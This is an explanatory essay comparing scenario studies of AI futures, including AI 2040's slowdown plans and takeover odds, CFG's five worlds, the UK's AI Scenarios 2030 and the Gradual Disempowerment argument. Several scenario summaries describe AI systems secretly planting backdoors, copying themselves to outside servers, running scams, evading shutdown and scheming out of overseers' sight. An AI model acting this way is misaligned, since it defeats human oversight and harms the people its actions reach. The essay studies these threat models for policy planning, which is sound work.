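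| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
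| C: spending the lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: shutdown | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "Other" |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Other published figures differ. Rodriguez and Cox, who recorded their interview on 27 and 28 July, report that the authors gave a 5–20% chance to "Plan A (or something like it)". The later range of 3–15% may be lower because it covers Plan A alone. Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, while Lifland's figures imply a 28% risk of an AI takeover, though these two figures may not measure quite the same thing either.

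Kokotajlo and his co-author Ryan Greenblatt disagree much more about how dangerous AI is than about how much a slowdown would help. Kokotajlo puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 70% under Plan C and 90% under Plan D. Greenblatt puts it at about 20% and 45%. Even a bad slowdown lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in Kokotajlo's estimate and 25 in Greenblatt's. The estimates for the two plans rest on somewhat different assumptions, so the match is only approximate. But it suggests that people can disagree about the odds of disaster and still agree that the president should avoid Plan D.

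All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D, the option they like least, the most likely. They also worked out the five options in very unequal detail. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's launch, one of them said he had let the shorter scenarios end without a definite outcome. AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* invites other people to write rival plans, because nobody has published one in nearly as much depth. Until somebody does, readers are comparing plans even though the team has explored Plan A's problems much more than those of the others.

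### What the president's choice leaves undecided

Under Plan A, the president proposes to end the race and China accepts. For the rest of 2029 the two countries use only crude measures that are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare large chip purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s (a standard AI chip) or the equivalent, which cost about $100 million. Investigators cannot trace about 1% of the computing power sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers. Satellite images later reveal half of this missing computing power, and both governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. All new training runs stop. Existing models keep serving customers while each side fits the other's data centres with devices that would reveal any new training.

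The equipment for this needs to be almost ready before the president takes office. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, and Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the first hardware at a few billion dollars. Without preparation, the AI Futures Project warns, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. A president could still choose Plan A then, but it would cost far more and be much harder to defend.

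Most of the world has joined the agreement by 2030, when its members let research restart under four principles. They will slow down whenever safety requires it. They will publish almost all AI research but keep customers' conversations private. They will let companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. They will also favour reversible progress, which in practice means bigger data centres rather than better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

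The United States and China then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, deciding each time whether to go on. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they pause to work on alignment. Because they don't assume these systems are trustworthy, they keep them in heavily guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo expects developers will have to stop several times before reaching superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs.

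In 2040 regulators let development towards superintelligence resume, and people hand over so much to AI systems that they can no longer shut them all down. A president can leave the 2029 deal, but nobody can undo this handover, so it is arguably the more decisive moment in *AI 2040*, even though it comes eleven years after the president's choice. Alexander says that superintelligence follows the handover so soon only for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems need until 2100 to be sure superintelligence is safe, people should give them that long.

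Alexander's main worry about waiting too long before the handover is that the deal will collapse. The New START nuclear treaty was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A's deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of surviving from 2029 to 2040. At 10% a year, that falls to 31%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on later governments. Americans will elect a president in 2032 and 2036, and either winner could abandon the agreement.

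A collapse of the deal could also leave the world worse off than before, because countries keep building data centres during the slowdown. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it nine or ten times as fast. A final sprint to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might then take five or six weeks. Under Plan A, each country therefore builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China building in Canada and America in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own data centres there rather than let the other have them, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had at the start.

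Kokotajlo pictures the deal in Plan A as constant contact between hundreds of officials in each government, rather than a treaty signed once by two leaders. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he compared it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs were in constant touch about invasions and supplies, even though the two countries had been close to enemies before and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project throughout. The president's announcement would begin this work, but the slowdown would consist mostly of routine decisions too small and numerous for a scenario to show.

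One plan can also turn into another. According to the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. A participant in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, a discussion from September 2026, expects that a shutdown deal under Plan S would eventually dissolve and the world would have to choose again among Plans A to D. A president who picks the wrong slowdown may therefore be able to correct the mistake, though Plan D would allow about a year to notice it.

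### Would either government agree?

Two of the ten main objections in thezvi's collection are that America would never do this and that China wouldn't either. Alexander argues that China has reasons to accept, since its leaders also fear social disruption and uncontrolled AI, and an enforced tie would be better for them than a race they are losing. Yishan replies that China might accept equality with America but not a deal that makes American superiority permanent. This objection applies to Plan A as written, which gives the United States 35% of computing power and robots, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. Alexander concedes that if Yishan is right, probably no terms would satisfy both sides. He adds that peace treaties often include concessions that looked impossible until they were signed. That is true, but it only takes into account negotiations that succeeded.

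Another critic cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, particularly if America chose Canada because it is easy to invade. But Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could go ahead, at greater risk, without the arrangement for destroying data centres.

A commenter on the launch post argued that Plan A can appear on the ballot only if the candidates already believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. Most politicians treat AI and China as unrelated issues. If voters are angry with AI companies, the commenter argued, candidates will compete to offer the simplest remedy, a government takeover of the companies. Plan B includes a takeover, but only as part of a struggle with China. A takeover driven by domestic anger would be far easier to explain at a rally than Plan A, which takes 90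 pages, but it is not among the five options.

The general reply to such objections is that politics can change quickly in a crisis. thezvi points out that hardly anyone in January 2020 predicted months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in cash payments. This is a good reason not to dismiss Plan A, but a frightened government could just as easily turn to sabotage. AI 2040 gives Plan B odds at least as high as Plan A's.

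Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario before publication, objects that readers cannot tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. One example is the American economy, which grows by about 50% in 2032 even though Axios summed up the proposal as slowing everything down. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that such growth is realistic. Slower growth wouldn't change the recommendation much, according to thezvi. But it might make the deal less durable. Permits for computing power and robots fund a dividend of $45,000 for every American adult in 2032, and people who have lost their jobs would have less reason to support a slowdown if the dividend were much smaller.

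The slowdown could also fade away after the president makes the right choice. A commenter on the launch discussion imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method for making its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow the improvement of algorithms by more than half. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* similarly argues that the plan's main weakness is conduct rather than technology.

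The story about the fish is an example of drift during a deliberate slowdown. Its author would rather have governments destroy chip factories and the machines that equip them, since physical objects are easier to control than ideas. One of the AI 2040 team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if everyone else had given theirs up. Romeo Dean, another AI 2040 author, has conceded that publishing all research will not slow progress enough by itself and that most of the slowing has to come from regulation.

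### Domestic rules first

Kokotajlo told Lawfare on 3 August that he regrets how little of importance happens in the scenario before the United States makes a deal with China. People who favour a hard line on China say the United States cannot restrain its own companies until China agrees to do the same. He thinks it is more realistic for the United States to act first, because Americans want regulation for reasons unrelated to China, and China is more likely to join a scheme that the United States has already started.

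Two days later his team published *How to pace the US frontier*, which it had written in under a week after employees of AI companies appealed for the ability to slow down. It says that domestic regulation may come first in practice and an international agreement afterwards. The team proposes four measures, starting with the easiest:

1. The government orders a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including those that companies use only internally.
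2. Companies must spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers, for example, and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. Publication removes most of the temptation to disguise other research as safety work, since competitors would share the benefits.
3. Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This is a longer version of the wait that Amodei has proposed.
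4. Outside assessors with employees' access to each company estimate the risk it is creating, and the government sets a maximum.

The team would use either the second measure or the third, but not both. It considers the fourth the best in principle, because that measure rewards a company for working more safely, not just more slowly. The fourth is also the easiest to abuse, since a government could punish a company it disliked by pressuring the assessors. As an example of a limit, the team suggests a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of a catastrophe within 18 months would be $1-0.99^{54}$, or about 42%. The team admits that this limit is enormously high by aviation standards. It chose the limit because it thinks a full-speed intelligence explosion might carry a 75% risk, and that about 40% may be the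 best America can manage alone while staying ahead of China.

If the United States slowed down alone, China could overtake it. AI Futures Project expects that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The United States could speed up again if China came close. Domestic rules can therefore gain about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

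Lifland's estimates suggest this limited gain is still worth a lot. Replacing Plan D with domestic regulation raises the chance of a great future from 10% to 25%, and replacing it with Plan A raises it to 42%. Domestic regulation thus provides nearly half the benefit of Plan A without requiring China's agreement. On these figures, someone with limited influence should concentrate on domestic rules if they are more than about twice as likely to succeed as a deal with China. Success at home might also make the deal more likely, which strengthens the case for starting there. Kokotajlo seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, he asked for more transparency and for companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to about 10%.

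If domestic rules come first, the president's choice in 2029 matters much less. The government could impose a pause, replace it with limits on computing power, adjust those limits as auditors report their effects, and invite China to join at any stage. Some measures might need only an agreement among companies or enforcement by individual states. A president could still cancel everything or refuse to begin. But each step would make the next one easier by setting a precedent and training people to carry it out, and a president in 2029 would inherit whatever their predecessor had built.

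The team disagrees about when to slow AI development. All its members would slow it sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think slowing sharply today would clearly be good, while others think it would help little or not at all. They all support trying out milder measures now, partly because waiting for the milestone is risky. The government might change its mind in the meantime, or people might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the milestone after it had passed more dangerous ones.

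Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has suggested that people who doubt AI is dangerous and people who fear it could agree beforehand on a list of events, such as unemployment above 25%. Both sides would promise to become much more open to a slowdown if enough of those events happened. They could both accept this because each expects to be proved right. The idea appeals to thezvi, but he asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, given how often people have ignored warnings they once considered obvious.

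## The Centre for Future Generations: separate worlds with several endings

*Advanced AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at CFG in Brussels (2025), describes five worlds, each with two endings. The worlds differ almost from the start, whereas *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* each begin with a single history and split it at a late decision. *Advanced AI* sorts its worlds by how fast AI progresses and by how few developers control it.

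The stories, which also appear in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, begin in mid-2025, and most end between 2028 and 2032. Each opens with a list of assumptions. CFG does not say what separates the two endings of each world, so the last column of the table is inferred from the stories.

| Scenario | Assumptions from the start | Two endings | What separates the endings |
|---|---|---|---|
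| Plateau | Good training data runs short and investment dries up | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | Whether one very large training run works |
| Big AI | Only a few American companies can afford to compete at the frontier | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | How far Washington's restrictions on open models reach |
| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own development, alignment is hard, and a crisis brings governments together | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | Whether alignment research succeeds |
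| Arms race | Governments treat AI as a military asset and cannot check on one another | Hot war; Multipolar world | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development, and rivalry overrides safety | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Whether AI systems really have the goals they appear to have |

Two of the five splits, Washington's restrictions and China's move against Taiwan, are decisions by identifiable people, but neither is a choice between racing and slowing down. The other three depend mostly on how the technology turns out.

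### Big AI, Arms race and Take-off

Commercial competition drives AI progress in Big AI. By early 2026, three American companies are almost level, and their own AI agents have made progress about 50% faster than in 2024. In Silicon blackmail, five companies come to dominate the market and lose interest in making their models more capable, because they can earn more by selling products to customers who have no alternative. CFG expects their training runs to grow more slowly as a result. This is neither a stall nor a slowdown in the strict sense, because the companies have not run out of money and are not acting out of caution. But it suggests that market power could slow progress even if nobody worried about safety.

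In Arms race, the pressure to race comes from governments. FrontierAI, the fictional company that leads in all five worlds, shows American officials in 2026 that its model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. The President starts a secret project with the three leading companies. China finds out and starts its own, and in 2027 Chinese agents steal several of FrontierAI's models. In July 2028 China, fearing that it is losing, proposes a joint pause in military AI development and links the pause to its demands on Taiwan. The United States refuses because it could not verify China's compliance.

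A month later, in Multipolar world, China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action. The United States then agrees to pause some of its military AI programmes if China does the same, although it still has no reliable way to check that China has complied. Auditors from other countries arrive at data centres and chip factories only afterwards. Frightened governments might therefore agree to a pause first and work out verification later, but the truce in this story is very fragile.

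Take-off has the most dramatic incident and the least restraint. Companies automate their own research with government support, and when FrontierAI's competitor EthosAI urges the government to slow development, officials ignore it. In 2029 terrorists use an open model, which anyone can download, to help create a virus that they release at an airport. A few people die before a lockdown stops the outbreak. The public is furious, and governments respond with laboratory controls, faster vaccine development and ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings, but they do not slow AI down. Progress slows only in 2032, in The cognitive revolution, when people decide to think about what future they want before going further. CFG says this happens "not from failure, but from choice". By then AI systems have been running whole organisations for two years and people mostly approve their recommendations,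 so it is unclear whether the choice is theirs.

### Plateau: a stall is not a slowdown

By late 2026 in Plateau, developers have used up the good data on the internet and an economic downturn has frightened investors. FrontierAI bets on one last training run, with five times the computing power used for any public model. In A bright winter, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares plunge and start-ups give up their grander ambitions. In Decentralised mayhem, the run succeeds. FrontierAI makes the same decision in both endings, so the branch point is a chance event that depends on a fact about the technology nobody could know beforehand.

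A bright winter has much of what people want from a slowdown. Most people have time to adapt, doctors learn to cross-check AI's recommendations, and international rules make the materials for biological weapons harder to get. But the delay happens without anyone choosing it, so no one can extend it. In its background notes to the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations expects governments to feel less urgency when progress slows and to limit themselves mostly to national or regional rules. A stall may therefore leave them no better able to slow AI down on purpose when progress resumes.

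In "Decentralised mayhem", policymakers treat FrontierAI's success as an isolated case. Four months later its competitor OmniAI releases a similarly capable open model. Outsiders defeat the model's safeguards against misuse by December 2027, and criminals use the altered copies in a wave of cyberattacks. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models that take more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, but they cannot recall the ones already online. The ban also does little to slow development, because companies that keep their models private go on to build stronger ones and sell them as protection.

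Plateau has matched events less well than the other four worlds. In the scenario, AI progress is flattening by late 2026, but METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up at that time.

### Diplomacy: from a breach to a treaty

Diplomacy relies most on international cooperation, some of which begins before the crisis. In 2026 the most cautious American developer reports that one of its models nearly copied itself to an outside server. This alarms experts, but few politicians notice. American, European and Chinese researchers start working together more closely, and in September the UK and Canada host an AI Security Summit. China is not formally invited, but many of its leading researchers attend. The summit sets up a working group on how to verify future treaties.

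FrontierAI releases an agent called Nova in September 2027, after government testers first ask for a delay and then give conditional approval. Months earlier, while helping engineers improve the company's security, Nova had secretly built several backdoors into FrontierAI's systems. After the release, a user presses Nova to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers, where the copies run scams and commit small thefts. The copies take about $140,000 before researchers at a non-profit spot them and FrontierAI, the US military's Cyber Command and cloud companies shut them down.

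Politicians react to the breach within weeks. The President asks American companies to pause further releases, and early in 2028 governments meet in Washington. They pool money for alignment research, announce a global institute in London and make vague plans for an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. The European Commission promises 35% of the computing power in its new AI data centres to safety and security research. But none of this sets a lasting limit on AI, and by mid-2028 American and Chinese companies are working on more capable models again, with better security and more spending on alignment.

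An announcement by EthosAI in February 2029 finally leads to a limit. The company says that it cannot safely release its newest model. Its filters detect 95% of attempts to get round the model's safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists make a bioweapon. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 14 of them would have about a 51% chance of getting through at least once ($1-0.95^{14}$). EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of capability, including those that companies use only internally.

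The President's advisers split between those who mainly fear AI and those who mainly fear China. The President then calls China's leader on a hotline set up after the breach. Neither leader will stop development at home, but they agree to keep more capable models off the market, improve data centre security and ban open models that take more than $10^{27}$ operations to train. Each side can check that the other is complying because public releases are easy to see, while neither could check on secret research.

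The deal comes more than a year after the breach and mainly limits what the public can use. The breach helped because it made politicians take earlier safety research seriously, led to the hotline, and convinced some of the President's advisers that AI itself was the greatest threat. But researchers were already in contact before the breach, work on verification had already begun, and the leaders acted only after a company had asked for limits on its own products.

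The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that meaningful cooperation might become feasible "only after incidents serious enough" to force leaders to act. The Diplomacy scenario is not evidence for this, because it assumes that a crisis sparks cooperation and describes how that cooperation might unfold. In the Take-off scenario, which assumes that rivalry overrides safety, a deadlier incident leads to no limits on AI development.

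The outcome after the hotline deal depends largely on research. In Licensed utopia, FrontierAI announces in October 2029 that it can detect deception inside AI models, and six months later researchers have a dependable way to prevent models from scheming. Governments then negotiate for about a year and sign a treaty in 2031, roughly four years after the breach. Companies need licences and may develop models only up to a shared threshold, which members review every year and can raise by a large majority. They raise it in 2032, then temporarily suspend new licences after a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model. Governments in this ending must therefore keep deciding how fast to go, as they do under Plan A in *AI 2040*.

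In Unstable pause, developers switch to models whose reasoning people can no longer read, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The hotline deal makes the problem worse because it stops companies from releasing their best models. Foreign safety institutes and universities have to test their ideas on older models, which may be too weak to hide anything, while the companies keep improving the models they use internally. As a result, the deal slows outside safety research more than AI development.

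In July 2031, FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new President to reconsider the pause. The President approves a one-year trial of AI researchers in secure government data centres, China follows within days, and generals on both sides privately treat the trial as a sprint. Neither government has formally abandoned the pause, so the two countries are drifting towards a race under an agreement meant to prevent one.

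### How CFG chose its worlds

CFG built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change decisions about AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits to AI development. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* instead scores each scenario on six scales.

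Nine such questions give $2^9=512$ combinations of answers. The staff compared two or three answers at a time and discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not compete so hard over a technology that was improving more slowly. Rejecting one pair of answers like this removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the full list. The staff grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts.

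CFG chose its scenarios for usefulness as well as probability. It left out futures where powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, even though it did not think them unlikely, because futures with misuse are more useful for planning. The mix of scenarios is therefore a poor guide to how likely each outcome is. One of the five centres on a government-led slowdown, but that does not mean such a slowdown has a 20% chance.

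The method also leaves out some likely causes of a slowdown. CFG considered a public backlash in which more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese want to shut AI progress down. It also considered a leading company crossing a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the required protections. It left both out of the nine questions because it saw them mainly as causes of other things on the list, such as a treaty, and this avoids counting the same development twice. But anyone who wants to bring about a treaty needs to know what could cause one, and no two worlds in the set differ only in whether the public turns against AI.

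Özcan and colleagues say in their abstract that they identify "key decision points for policymakers", and they draw attention to emerging safety risks, concentrated control and gaps in international coordination. These are policy issues rather than moments when somebody has to choose. The stories contain many such moments, including OmniAI's release, China's offer of a pause and the hotline call, but CFG does not mark them as decision points or explain what a different choice would have changed.

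### Getting from one world to another

Of the scenarios in the set, Diplomacy and Arms race come closest to a fork between slowing and racing. CFG assumes that in both worlds the computing power used for the largest training runs at first grows 3.25-fold a year, and that AI's ability to automate research develops in much the same way until 2027. By 2029, however, relations between Washington and Beijing are very different in the two worlds.

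It is hard to tell why Arms race leads to a race and Diplomacy doesn't, because so much else differs between them. In Arms race, a trade war has fed hostility towards China, American intelligence finds evidence of a planned invasion of Taiwan, and security agencies get early access to the best models. In Diplomacy, a crisis in the Middle East keeps both governments busy, and their defence departments don't know what the companies' internal models can do. CFG recommends much more technical expertise throughout government, although the comparison, taken literally, suggests that governments can avoid an arms race by staying ignorant of AI. In *AI 2027*, the endings share the same history up to the committee's vote, so readers can see what the vote changes.

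In return, CFG's stories don't make everything depend on one meeting. Progress slows after a failed training run, under an oligopoly, during a nuclear standoff and through a treaty, and similar incidents lead to quite different responses. Planners can also use the worlds without knowing which one they are in. For CFG's 2026 follow-up, *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members scored more than forty policies for Europe and kept twenty that would be useful in all five worlds. The follow-up also adds credible evidence of catastrophic risk as a second possible trigger for Diplomacy, so cooperation no longer depends on an accident.

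One of the twenty policies is to develop technology for verifying international agreements. CFG considers it essential in Diplomacy and Arms race and less urgent in Plateau, where building it early would still help "if scenarios shift". Of the twenty, this policy is probably the best candidate for moving the world towards a slowdown, since the United States rejects China's offer in Arms race for lack of verification. But it may not be enough, because in Diplomacy work on verification starts in 2026 and the technology still isn't ready when the two presidents speak in 2029.

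Choosing policies that work in every world also disadvantages policies that would mainly prevent one of them. A well-timed diplomatic offer might stop an arms race before it began but achieve nothing in Plateau. It would therefore score poorly, even if it were the most valuable thing a government could do.

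## Scenarios without a fork: the UK government and gradual disempowerment

The five futures in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* rarely show anyone making the choices that led to them. Each one describes the world in 2030 under six headings, covering matters such as how capable AI has become and how well countries cooperate. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, by contrast, people still place hotline calls and order blockades.

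### Five futures on six scales

The Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, so that officials could test policies against several futures. More than 70 experts contributed. The team chose five factors that seemed important and uncertain, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes $2^5=32$ combinations. It discarded the implausible ones, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. For the new edition of June 2026, the office rewrote all the scenario narratives, replaced one scenario with a more hopeful one called Augmented Growth, and separated job losses from AI adoption to make a sixth factor. The office doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is.

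Each scale runs from 1 to 5. A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier. A high security score means AI systems stay under control and misuse does less damage.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
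| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Racing and cooperating are opposite ends of a scale from 1 to 5 here. At 1, rivalry over the most powerful and most militarised AI leads to conflict and disrupts the supply of chips. At 5, countries still compete and build military AI, but they agree on shared standards. Even in Augmented Growth, which scores 5, countries increasingly suspect one another of evading the standards and find it hard to check. The scale makes it easy to consider a policy that would raise cooperation from 2 to 3, an improvement that a scenario set with only a race and a slowdown leaves out.

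However, a deliberate slowdown has no obvious place on these scales. At the bottom of the capability scale, technical and economic constraints slow progress, and at the top of the cooperation scale, countries share standards but don't limit the pace. The most cooperative world has faster AI progress than Slow Burn or Open Frontier, and nobody deliberately slows frontier development in any of the five scenarios. The office left out British policy because officials are supposed to add their own, but that doesn't explain why no other government or company slows down.

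### What happens when progress slows

In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress stalls and AI companies' share prices fall. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and specialised data and reach the limits of current model designs. In Open Frontier, a conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips.

AI still becomes much more useful. A capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and in both worlds AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts at cybersecurity by 2030. The UK government expects companies to keep finding new ways to build existing models into products and workplaces even if the models improve slowly.

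The dangers also continue during a stall. In Open Frontier, AI systems that have escaped their operators' control gather resources and evade shutdown, while criminals automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. In both scenarios, investors' cutbacks also reduce safety research, so a stall provides more time but leaves fewer researchers to use it. People who choose to slow down can instead move staff and computing power to safety work. The office adds that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough.

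Several scenarios do mention events that helped bring them about. Apart from the market crash and the conflict, the most relevant are warning events. In Augmented Growth, dangerous malfunctions and misuse have led to better safety research and pushed governments to cooperate. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the incident as isolated for fear of losing the race. The office does not date these incidents, describe a meeting that followed or explain why people took them seriously in only one of the two scenarios. A very similar memo leads to the committee vote in *AI 2027*. None of the UK scenarios depends on a named decision to race or slow down, and the office expects the real future to mix the scenarios or move from one to another.

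Nobody decides that AI should be in charge in either Transformation Economy or Take-Off. In Transformation Economy, people keep the final say over strategy but overrule AI "less and less". By 2030 in Take-Off, they approve almost everything AI recommends, often without fully understanding it.

### How people could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of drift could itself be an existential catastrophe, because people could permanently lose control of their societies without any sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take over. The economy, the state and culture currently serve people's interests reasonably well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to function. The paper argues that this second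 reason matters more than we notice, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

In the economy, consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. People can mostly buy what they want because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, workers lose their wages and the power to strike. A company that insists on close human supervision would probably lose business to one that doesn't. Students and employers would stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to acquire, which would make the remaining workers easier to replace.

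Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to states funded by oil, which can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have little to fear from a tax revolt or a mutiny. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

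Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and increasingly consume culture could sustain such an ideology with few human followers. They could also develop persuasive new ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when a healthy state rescues a failing economy, it can move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their work. If it later becomes less democratic, they have little to bargain with. AI companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, so people who lose influence in the economy find it harder to keep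 influence over politics and culture.

People might stay comfortable, or even get richer, while making a smaller and smaller share of decisions. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities.

### Why nobody calls a halt

Each step in this process benefits whoever takes it. The hospital shortens its queues, the ministry answers letters faster, and a lonely person has somebody to talk to. The AI systems may all do exactly what their operators ask, so safety testing any one of them would reveal no problem. This process therefore has no equivalent of Agent-4 in "AI 2027", whose scheming is exposed through a leaked memo.

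Wages, the most obvious indicator, could even be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Workers would be doing well when stopping was easiest. A country that stopped anyway would grow more slowly than its rivals, and it could end up weaker than countries whose citizens had given up more control.

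A point of no return can exist without anyone noticing it. In an invented example, a society hands over 50 functions to AI one at a time, and each step removes 3% of its remaining chance of reversing course. After all 50 steps, the chance is $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%, of its starting value. It drops below half its starting value at the 23rd step, which is no larger or more alarming than the 22nd. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such thresholds among their open research questions, so they don't claim that every moment is equally good for acting.

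*Gradual Disempowerment* is one of several accounts of this type. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as many small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event would be a poor branch point for a scenario because society would already have lost its ability to recover.

A slowdown like those in the forked scenarios would not necessarily stop gradual disempowerment. Even if training runs halted, as they do under Plan A in *AI 2040*, employers could still replace staff with the models they already have. A slowdown would still help, because gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people at nearly everything. At the level AI reaches in Slow Burn, skilled people are still better at negotiating, setting goals and making sensitive judgements.

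*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This seems true of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which explains in detail why organisations would adopt AI but mostly assumes that AI will keep improving. The argument is best read as conditional. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people almost everywhere, drift alone could disempower them.

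### Slow adoption and ordinary correction

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also describes drift, but an optimistic version. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use the products well. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if the methods improve extremely fast, because they think most benefits and harms come from use.

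Their main evidence is how long organisations take to adopt a technology when mistakes have serious consequences. A tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the infection. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

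This delay gives people time to correct mistakes in the usual way. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect races to deploy AI to be similar and want regulators to deal with them industry by industry. They explicitly leave out military AI, which is a large omission for anyone worried about a race between the United States and China.

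The optimists and pessimists disagree most directly about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to put companies that keep people in control at a disadvantage, while Narayanan and Kapoor think badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They observe that Waymo, a cautious maker of self-driving cars, has outlasted more reckless competitors. Yet they concede that if a person had to approve every action, either the approvals would become a formality or the product would lose out to a less safe one. They put more trust in audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

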